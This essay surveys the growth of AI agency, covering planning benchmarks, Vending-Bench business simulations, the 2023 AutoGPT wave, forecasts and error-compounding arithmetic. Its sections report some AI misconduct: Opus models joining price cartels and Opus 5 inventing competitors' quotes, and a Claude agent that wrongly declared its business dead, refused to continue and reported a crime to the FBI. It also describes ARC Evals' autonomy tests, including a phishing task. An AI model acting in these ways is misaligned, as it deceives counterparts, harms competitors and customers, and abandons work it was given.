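Persistence is an old ability, but its simplest forms are easy to program. A few lines of code can retry a lost connection every ten seconds for years, which is roughly what *E. coli* does when it tumbles. This is a counterexample to the idea that older abilities are harder to copy, which also implies that planning a month's work should be fairly easy for machines. It is much harder to program a machine to tell, in unfamiliar circumstances, whether an effort is making progress. Rats do this well, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to when it announced the closure of a vending business that was still running.

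The prediction about planning has been more accurate. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that the time agents can sustain their work grew from minutes to hours in two years, and by November 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. Writing software is a very recent occupation, and some people are far better at it than others, so in December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering early, along with the abstract parts of research. He also expected it to take over parts of senior management, because running a large organisation is a new skill that people are bad at. Management mostly involves pursuing goals over months and years, so by his reasoning that kind of long-range agency should be one of the easier things to automate, although he warned that good training data for it would be especially scarce.

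It is less clear how much of a manager's work this covers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cautions that researchers disagree about whether benchmark task lengths carry over to messier work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats persistence as several abilities, such as resuming a paused task or keeping a skill for later use. It finds much stronger evidence that agents can complete tasks with a definite end than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. In October 2025, Karpathy guessed that agents able to do an employee's work were about a decade away. That now looks too long for programming, but he meant a colleague who remembers what people tell it, and Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, still couldn't keep track of its own orders.

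Evolution may not be needed to explain any of this. Software comes with plentiful examples and tests that a program can run, so an account based on missing practice, memory and feedback predicts the same early gains. Vision can help separate the two explanations because it is a very old ability with plenty of data. Animals have depended on it for half a billion years, and in 1988 it was one of Moravec's main examples of a hard problem. Yet AI as Normal Technology points out that computers improved dramatically at recognising objects around 2012, once researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips. Large collections of labelled photographs also helped. Vision's ancient origin did not keep it hard for computers for long after the data and computing power arrived, which suggests that an ancient origin won't keep persistence hard either.

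### Whether text already teaches agency

Gwern, who predicted in an essay that people would turn AI tools into agents, rejects the idea that text teaches only knowledge. People are agents, so a model that learns to predict what they wrote is learning to imitate agents. Engineers call this behavioural cloning. A program can learn to drive the same way, by predicting what a human driver will do next. Gwern pointed out that language models write plans without being asked, and that engineers had used them to control robots without further training and got useful results. On this view, the models had a great deal of agency from the start.

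Much of this is right. A model can better predict the next page of a detective story if it keeps track of what the detective wants and has already ruled out. Some text also records trial and error, such as a forum thread in which someone spends three days trying to get a printer to work. Karpathy's early agent is also evidence for Gwern's view, because operating web pages became workable for agents only once they included a language model.

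But a program that learns by imitation can learn only what the records contain, and pull requests leave out mistakes, much as Gwern's records of expert Go games do. The NVIDIA experiment can support either side. Training on the programmers' records hardly improved the agent, which counts against Gwern. Training on the agents' logs helped more, even though they came to only about ten billion tokens, compared with the trillions a large model reads in pretraining. If so few examples can make a difference, the model may already have learned most of what it needed from ordinary text.

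The speed of the later gains also favours a moderate version of Gwern's claim. In April 2025, Patel argued that turning a text predictor into a good chatbot had taken only about 1% more compute, that reasoning had also taken little, and that long-term agency might be the same. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only after years of preparation. He thought that in three or five years people might look back and find that whatever had unlocked agency was fairly simple. For software, agency took less than two years. Such quick progress would be hard to explain if text had taught the models nothing about how to act, because reinforcement learning would have had to start again from random key presses. But the agents of 2023 had been trained on much the same kind of text, and they were not reliable.

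### Whether the paradox rests on selected examples

A more basic objection is that Moravec's paradox was never an established fact. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his critique for AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Such a sample would include many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices. AI researchers find the easy ones boring and make no progress on the hard ones, so they talk about neither. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty are bound to look opposed. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* offers the similar explanation that people remember the surprising cases and forget the others.

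This also applies to the newer version. People are more likely to report that an agent sold metal cubes at a loss than that a program has backed up the same files every night for ten years. The objection is a good reason not to use the paradox as a law for forecasting, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the lag itself. METR's estimate that GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes came from a whole set of tasks, and it needs an explanation whether or not it follows from a general law.

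Narayanan suggests an explanation unrelated to biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, but a program that wrote millions of legal arguments would get no such feedback on which were good. This fits the gains of 2025 and 2026, which have been largest in software and much less certain in shops and cafés. Narayanan also claimed that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". That claim is less convincing now that OpenAI's research system can do some days-long tasks, though only well-defined ones and under human direction.

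He also warned that the paradox offers false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough could come at any time, even in a field that is hard according to the paradox. The same warning would have applied to agency. When Erdil and Besiroglu gave their interview, the best agents could do software tasks that took a person an hour or two. About nineteen months later, the best agents could do the week-long tasks.

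## Evidence that models could describe plans they could not carry out

Claudius announced that it would abolish its discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have been unable to hold a price, it may have had the ability but no training that rewarded it for following through, or its plan may have sounded better than it was. Researchers have compared models' words with their actions under more controlled conditions and found some evidence for each explanation. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) best separates these explanations. The model in the study worked out the right move 87% of the time, but even then it usually made a different one.

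### Plans that failed on paper

The earliest of these tests asked models only to write a plan, not to act on it. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave models puzzles from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI planning in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks into stacks. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue one on the red. A correct plan puts the red block on the table, then picks up the blue block and stacks it on the red. A plan that starts by picking up the blue block may read just as well, but it breaks the rules, and a program can catch the error by checking each step.

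*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, a version of it that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and the open model BLOOM on Blocksworld problems. All three did poorly, although no problem had more than five blocks and most needed eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary trial with people, 70% found an optimal plan. GPT-4, later tested on the same group's fuller benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), did better but still failed most of the Blocksworld tests. It did best when it only had to handle a restated goal, which is easier than finding a new plan.

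These results suggest that many of the early models' plans were bad, and an agent that followed them faithfully would have failed. But some of the errors came from misreading the puzzle. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models often mistook the starting position when given PlanBench's original prompt, so the researchers had the model restate the position in a few words, such as "yellow on red; blue; orange", before planning.

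Wording also affected which model looked better. In *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the original prompts but not on the researchers' own problems. Even with better wording, success fell as the puzzles grew from 8 blocks to 20. All of these results come from models that date from 2020 to 2024, so they don't show how well the models of 2026 can plan.

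### Good advice and bad play

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models act on correct knowledge, using a benchmark of six games. The easiest takes a person seconds to learn and has instructions like "go to the blue ball". The hardest, NetHack, is a dungeon game that takes people years to master and can take hundreds of thousands of moves to win. Averaged over all the games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o each scored about a third of the maximum. In NetHack, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored less than 2% of the maximum.

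The researchers also asked seven models about mistakes that beginners make in NetHack, then checked whether the same models made those mistakes when they played. Three of the mistakes came up often enough to compare:

| Mistake | Models that knew to avoid it | Of these, made it anyway | Models that did not know | Of these, made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
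| Climbing the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Overall, models that knew to avoid a mistake still made it in 7 of 14 cases, and models that did not know made it in 6 of 7. Knowing the right answer seems to have helped, but far less than one would expect it to help a person. The samples are small, and each model played only a few games.

Paglieri and colleagues called this a "knowing-doing gap". The quiz was easier than the game in one respect, because its question about rotten food identified the food as rotten, which a player has to notice for themselves. The models also saw only the last 16 observations and had to name their next move without reasoning first. They may have known that rotten food was dangerous but failed to recognise it in the game. This is a weaker explanation for why GPT-4o left the dungeon, since it had correctly answered that leaving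 ends the game.

These scores are also from 2024, but newer models still have some difficulty with games. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that the models learned from their mistakes when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

Schmied and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a game with almost nothing to overlook. The player faces a row of buttons and has 50 presses to collect the largest total reward. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average. A player who settles on the first decent button may never find the best one.

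A standard rule called the upper confidence bound deals with this by scoring each button as its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about it. In the researchers' worked example, the bonus after *n* presses is √(1/*n*). A red button with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, and a green one with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04, so the player should press red. An untried button gets an infinite score, so a player following the rule presses every button once before pressing any of them again.

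The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. It did all this within a single reply. Over 64 games of 50 presses each, they counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button on top, and 87% were correct. Yet even after a correct calculation, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call the greedy choice, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is more than half either way.)

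This experiment best distinguishes between the explanations. The researchers had checked the calculation, so a bad plan can't explain the failure. Forgetting can't explain it either, because the calculation and the press were only a few lines apart.

It is harder to tell whether the model lacked the ability to act on its calculation or only the training. Three further results point towards training:

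- When the software made the model try every button once at the start, Gemma 2 27B played almost as well as the rule. It could choose sensibly among buttons it had tried, but it rarely tried new ones.
- Reinforcement learning on the game's payouts improved two smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The smaller one came to try about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share from 50% to 70%.
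- Models that trained on 1.6 million moves made by the rule itself learned to play about as well as the rule.

The same training helped in noughts and crosses, where a win scored 1 and a loss −1. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The score reached only 0.45 when the researchers didn't list the legal moves, so the model was still poor at working them out itself.

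Schmied and colleagues did not directly measure whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its own reasoning. They counted how often correct reasoning led to the wrong action in the largest model, but they trained only the two smaller ones with reinforcement learning and did not publish a second count. They showed that this training produces better decisions. They also describe the gap between reasoning and action as narrowing, which is a plausible inference.

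Reasoning did affect what the models did. With ten buttons, models that answered without reasoning tried only a quarter of them, whereas the two larger models tried 65% when they reasoned first. BALROG demanded an immediate move, which may have made the gap it found look wider than it was. Gemma 2 27B was also a fairly small model even in 2025, and the game lasted only 50 presses.

A gap in ability that closes after modest training on the right task can close quickly, as it did for software in 2025 and 2026, so forecasts need to distinguish it from a gap that takes more to close. One could still fairly say that the model lacked the ability before that training, as a description of how it behaved at the time.

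### A business that closed after 18 days

Long tasks give a model many more ways to go wrong and make the cause of a failure harder to identify. In *Vending-Bench*, the simulated vending business, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate its machine. It ordered stock by email and sent a helper agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and finished with $476.

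Its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began with sensible decisions. The agent ordered stock and had the expected delivery date. It then treated the goods as delivered before they had arrived, and told the helper to fill the machine. The helper reported errors because there was no stock to load. The same mistake ruined runs by several models. Orders could arrive after the agent's morning check, and a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

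The agent concluded instead that the system had failed. It also got the rules wrong, treating ten days without sales as the condition for the business to fail, when the actual condition was ten days in a row of unpaid fees. It announced the closure, and when the daily fee continued, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When an automatic reminder prompted it to carry on, it refused on the grounds that "The business is dead", although by its own count it still had $476, which was plenty to run a vending machine.

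In its best run, the same model was still managing stock carefully at message 1,460. It ordered 60 cans of Red Bull after working out that it had 46 left, usually sold six or seven a day, and sold more at weekends. The human player never noticed the weekend pattern. The model evidently had much of the ability the task required, but it did not reliably use it after an early misunderstanding.

The run that ended with the agent contacting the FBI isn't a good example of a model failing to act on its words, because the agent said it was closing the business and then stopped running it. Its plan was bad because it rested on a false belief about a delivery, which the agent didn't check. Running out of memory doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the failure, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up.

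A run by OpenAI's o3-mini shows a much clearer gap. After a similar mistake about a delivery, the model began writing that it would use the tool that moves the simulation to the next day, without calling it. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The model was naming the right tool, and it had called its tools properly earlier in the run.

Claudius falls between these two cases. Its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it still sold goods at a loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that better tools or more capable models could correct most of its failures. With the discount codes, as in the button game, the agent reached the right conclusion and then went back to the option that brought an immediate reward, in this case a satisfied customer. The resemblance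 is only suggestive, because nobody trained the same model on shopkeeping and ran the shop again. *AutoVend* also points out that an agent's final balance is little help in explaining why it succeeded or failed.

### Later models

The real shops improved more slowly than the simulated ones at first. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. None of the agents running them had yet made a meaningful profit. By December 2025, Anthropic's shop was profitable and had expanded to New York and London. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent still made legal errors and could be manipulated by people.

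Andon Labs also made a harder version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each agent starts with $500, and its score is its average final bank balance over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported scores of just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest figure is not directly comparable with these because it comes from a different test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), published in August, gives Opus 5 an average balance of $11,182.

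These models finished with thousands of dollars, so they had largely overcome the kind of collapse that ended the 18-day run. They still fell well short of good management. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. No person has played the full year to test this calculation, so the true gap may be smaller.

The scores reflect more than competence, because an agent can also earn more by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The model still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier versions. The later Opus 5 was less honest and invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers.

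Opus 5 also acted against its own advice, but for a different reason from Claudius. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it later proposed minimum prices and dividing products among the competing machines. The simulation rewarded the agent for making money and not for obeying the law, and the agent could by then run the business well enough to pursue that reward. Weak planning or an inability to act therefore doesn't explain its behaviour very well.

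## The 2023 wave of autonomous agents and the forecasts around it

In spring 2023, two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, let almost anyone try to turn GPT-4 into an agent, though both mostly got stuck. They also prompted many predictions about what agents would do next, and enough time has passed to check many of these. People who expected capable agents soon were right that agents would improve, but their predictions were about two years too early. By the start of 2026, some careful forecasters were instead expecting progress to come later than it did.

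### A loop around GPT-4

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, as Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* AutoGPT was a simple scaffold that ran a language model in a loop. The user entered a role and up to five goals, and at each step the model replied with its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command for the software to run, such as searching the web or writing a file.

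The record of these steps soon outgrew the model's context window, so the software also saved material in a database and could search it for passages related to the current step. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* adds that each agent had a workspace for its files and could call the model a second time to criticise an action.

BabyAGI was simpler. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor, modelled it on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he does the first task on his list, adds tasks as they come up and reorders the list at night. BabyAGI used GPT-4 to do the same. Nakajima had originally wanted a company that GPT-4 could run by itself, but according to Kahn, his first version didn't carry out its responses, so a task such as "contact ten customers" would only have produced more text. Other programmers soon added the ability to act.

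### Where the runs stalled

Corin (2023), *Auto-GPT*, describes Dan Corin's third attempt at using AutoGPT, in April 2023. The first job he gave it was to manage an investment portfolio. The model reasoned that it should check the state of the market using reliable sources, and ran a web search. It then searched for the best-performing stocks and funds and downloaded a Forbes article. After that, it tried to download the same article again, and kept trying even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds instead.

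Corin started over with the same goals. This time the model wrote a five-step plan that included executing trades, but chose the command "do_nothing". When he asked for some stocks worth buying, the model produced the same plan and command.

Finally, Corin asked for a simple, healthy recipe. The model found a suitable website, failed several times to extract a recipe from it, then recommended Tuscan vegetable soup with a link that didn't work. He couldn't tell whether the site had moved the page or the model had made up the address. He concluded that AutoGPT could carry out many activities without accomplishing much.

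Failed loops also cost money, because OpenAI charged for every call. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record and the software sends the whole record each time. Twenty steps then require the model to read 105,000 tokens, and forty steps require 410,000, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the cost. Dropping the oldest steps saves money but may remove the agent's record of what it has already tried. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk from these programs, although he could easily imagine later versions that would be hard to control.

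### What ARC Evals measured

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, ran the most careful tests of the time. It wanted to know how close agents were to keeping themselves running without human help, by making money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and changing strategy when something failed. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* reports how each agent did on 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than running without human help.

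The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another three. All nine successes came from four tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles, and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

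In one run of more than a hundred actions, the researchers asked a GPT-4 agent to obtain a student's Harvard password through a fake email, with the student's consent. The agent delegated the research to a copy of itself but didn't mention Harvard, so the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent then made an unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's sign-up form. It got that far only because human overseers overrode ten refusals. The tests were meant to measure what the agents could do, regardless of whether they would refuse.

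The Claude agent's task was to make sure that the program running it would always restart after a failure. It guessed the program's location, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the program had been on that machine.

For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. The researchers had set the models to always choose the likeliest next piece of text, which makes runs easier to reproduce, but they acknowledged that the loops might depend on this setting. Each agent tried each task only once, so the difference between any two agents means little.

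Many people blamed the loops on short memory. *The Agency Overhang* (Ladish, 2023) warned that agency could arrive quickly, and one reader of the essay predicted that a version of GPT-4 with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, plus some small refinements, would fix the loops. The agent that got stuck on the sign-up form was using that version of GPT-4.

### Scoring the predictions of 2023

Many people were far more enthusiastic about autonomous agents than these results justified. In *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee describes bloggers and investors declaring AutoGPT the future while developers found it unfit for real products. Kahn wrote that users could have BabyAGI create and run a content marketing business, which is hard to reconcile with what ARC Evals found.

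Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *On AutoGPT* (2023) that AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing so far, though there were some reports that it helped with market research. He expected it to improve. He also described the views of the writer Sarah Constantin, who doubted that such programs would soon become agents in the full sense.

| Forecast from April 2023 | Forecaster | Score | Measure |
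|---|---|---|---|
| Agents like AutoGPT will stay severely limited in the short term | Mowshowitz | Right | 9 of 48 runs completed in ARC Evals' tests |
| They will start to matter economically with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that takes long | Mowshowitz | Early | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes |
| By the end of 2023, agents will be loose on the internet with no way to shut them down | Mowshowitz | Wrong | ARC Evals found agents far from able to sustain themselves |
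| Agents built on GPT-5 will be much more robust | Mowshowitz | Right | Horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to over two hours for GPT-5 |
| AI agents that threaten human survival will not arrive in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s | Constantin | Open | No such agent by late 2026 |

The second forecast is the hardest to score because "economically important" could mean many things. A company that used a simple agent to sort emails in 2024 might reasonably say that Mowshowitz was right.

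He was wrong that loops were "easy enough to fix". OpenAI's o3-mini still got stuck in one in 2025 while running the simulated vending business. But he was right that companies would find agents too valuable to give up on, whereas Constantin had thought the financial incentive to solve the remaining problems was fairly weak.

Safety warnings also had a mixed record. *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, a forum post from that spring, warned that someone could stumble on something very dangerous, though it left open whether AutoGPT itself was dangerous. Someone quickly built ChaosGPT, a version instructed to destroy humanity. It was harmless because agents like it struggled with tasks as simple as finding a soup recipe.

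Kinniment and colleagues made a more cautious forecast that has held up better. They concluded that their agents were far from surviving on their own, but that their tests could not rule out the next generation of models doing so. They also expected further training to produce much better agents, even if nobody trained them to be agents. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, gave a hint of this by completing a few more tasks than an earlier version. Companies later trained models specifically to act as agents, and horizons rose from minutes to days.

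They were less successful in predicting how regular the improvement would be, since they thought problems such as loops were unlikely to improve predictably as models grew. METR later found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That trend reflects new training methods as well as larger models, so it doesn't quite contradict their prediction, but few people reading the 2023 results would have expected such a smooth curve.

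### The year of agents

By the start of 2025, AI companies were promoting it as the year of agents. In January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year. The forecast was roughly right for programmers. The longest measured time horizon on software tasks reached almost five hours by the end of the year, and agents became a normal way to write code. The forecast was too early for most other jobs, as the slow progress of the real shops suggests.

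More precise forecasts for 2025 also tended to be too early. That April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's later review, estimates that progress ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. A different way of averaging gives 75%, but the group trusts it less. The group had expected the best agents to fix 85% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and found actual progress surprisingly slow.

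Some forecasts were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that models improved faster than the average forecast on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she was asked about but badly underestimated revenue. In December 2024 she predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of about $17 billion a year by December 2025. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Much of that money came from chatbots, so the total is weak evidence about agents specifically.

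### The opposite error

Agents had improved more slowly over the year than the boldest forecasts predicted, so it was reasonable to push dates back. The AI 2027 team calculated that, at 65% of the original pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence in their scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

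Cotra's forecast for 2026 was similarly restrained. On 14 January, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

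The size of the miss depends heavily on the doubling time. A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 16 hours after a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which Faisal gives as the pace in METR's November update, it reaches about 50 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted the faster pace but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The pace had not slowed as of November 2026.

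By then the horizon was about 40 hours. Cotra's January median was too low by less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the current rate, and the result was near the top of her range. Her March guess may turn out to be too high, since at the November pace the horizon would reach 100 hours around April 2027. But it is too early to call that guess wrong, because METR has so few tasks of this length that the true horizon could already be much higher.

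The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Cotra thought in March that agents could already do more than 100 hours of work on software jobs with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Its forecast for 90% reliability was only hours or days. All these predictions are compatible.

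In August, Cotra scored ten other forecasts from January in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that, overall, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was well ahead in mathematics, where several systems had perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but not in practical organisation. She had given agents an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, but couldn't find clear evidence that one had done so. A wedding for 100 guests, to which she had given 20%, was still well beyond them. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

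Forecasters' most consequential overcorrection may have been about AI research itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research work. Cotra thinks this points to much earlier dates than those in most outside forecasts, including *AI 2027*. The public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

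## How small errors add up over a long task, and what recovery changes

A model that answers 99% of exam questions correctly would look like an expert. But if a job has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job, it will succeed only about 37% of the time. Knowledge came before agency partly because an error rate that hardly matters in conversation can ruin a long task. This calculation leaves out repairs, however, and an agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed far more often.

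### The arithmetic of errors and repairs

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and the agent can't repair anything. It completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Now suppose the agent fixes each error with probability *r* before moving on. A step does lasting damage only if it goes wrong and the repair fails, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The agent then completes the task with probability

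[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^*n*

| Success per step | Chance of repairing an error | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes an error once in a hundred steps and fixes nine errors in ten is exactly as likely to succeed as one that makes an error once in a thousand steps and fixes none. The probability of success still falls towards zero as the task gets longer, because in this formula the agent has only one chance to fix each error.

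Real agents often get a chance to recover from errors. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes an alternative in which a run moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of getting back at every step. Say an agent on track has a 1% chance of going off at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of returning. Because returning is ten times as likely as going off, the agent spends about ten times as many steps on track as off over a long run. Its chance of being on track at the end is therefore about 91%, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000.

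For very long tasks, the rate of irreversible errors matters more than the overall error rate. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and one error in a hundred destroys something it can't replace. Permanent damage then occurs about once in 10,000 steps. The agent has roughly a 90% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps, but only a 37% chance over 10,000.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the no-repair model to METR's time horizons. He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each one. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

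S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T₅₀)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human expert, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, which serves as its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day completes a one-day task half the time and a two-day task a quarter of the time, because it has to get through both days without failing.

The formula also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(*t*) to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives an 80% horizon of *t* = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 × T₅₀. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR then put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Ord reasonably treated the difference as within the noise.

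Ord's model fits GPT-5 less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes from the 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but METR estimated about 25. It also overestimates the 80% horizons of other language models, making them about three times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this difference even if Ord is right about every individual task. Suppose GPT-5 had a half-life of 35 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 22 hours on the easy half. On 25-minute tasks, it would succeed on 61% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, an average of 80%. On 137-minute tasks, it would succeed on 7% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, an average of 50%. These half-lives are invented to match the two horizons, but METR did find such a mixture among the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

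Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In February 2026 he changed his mind about the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* adopts the curve S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/T₅₀)^*k*), which adds a parameter *k*. The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is lower. AI agents had a *k* of around 0.6, which would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes, much closer to METR's figure. People had a *k* of about 0.37, so their success declined more slowly than the agents' on very long tasks.

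The curve can't show that people are better at recovering from mistakes. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when METR's fitted curve has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant risks can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture in which the risk rises during each task. GPT-5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.18. The human figures also combine people of different abilities, which alone would make the curve flatter, as Ord pointed out in 2025.

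The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be very reliable. Ord notes that his newer curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but his puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's implies. So we don't really know how long a task agents can complete 99 times out of 100.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A model that is 99% accurate per step and doesn't correct its errors has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.75%, about 277. Each doubling takes half the accuracy gain of the one before, so quiz scores would almost stop rising while the length of achievable tasks kept doubling. Forecasters who watched only quiz scores would have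 been surprised by how quickly agency caught up.

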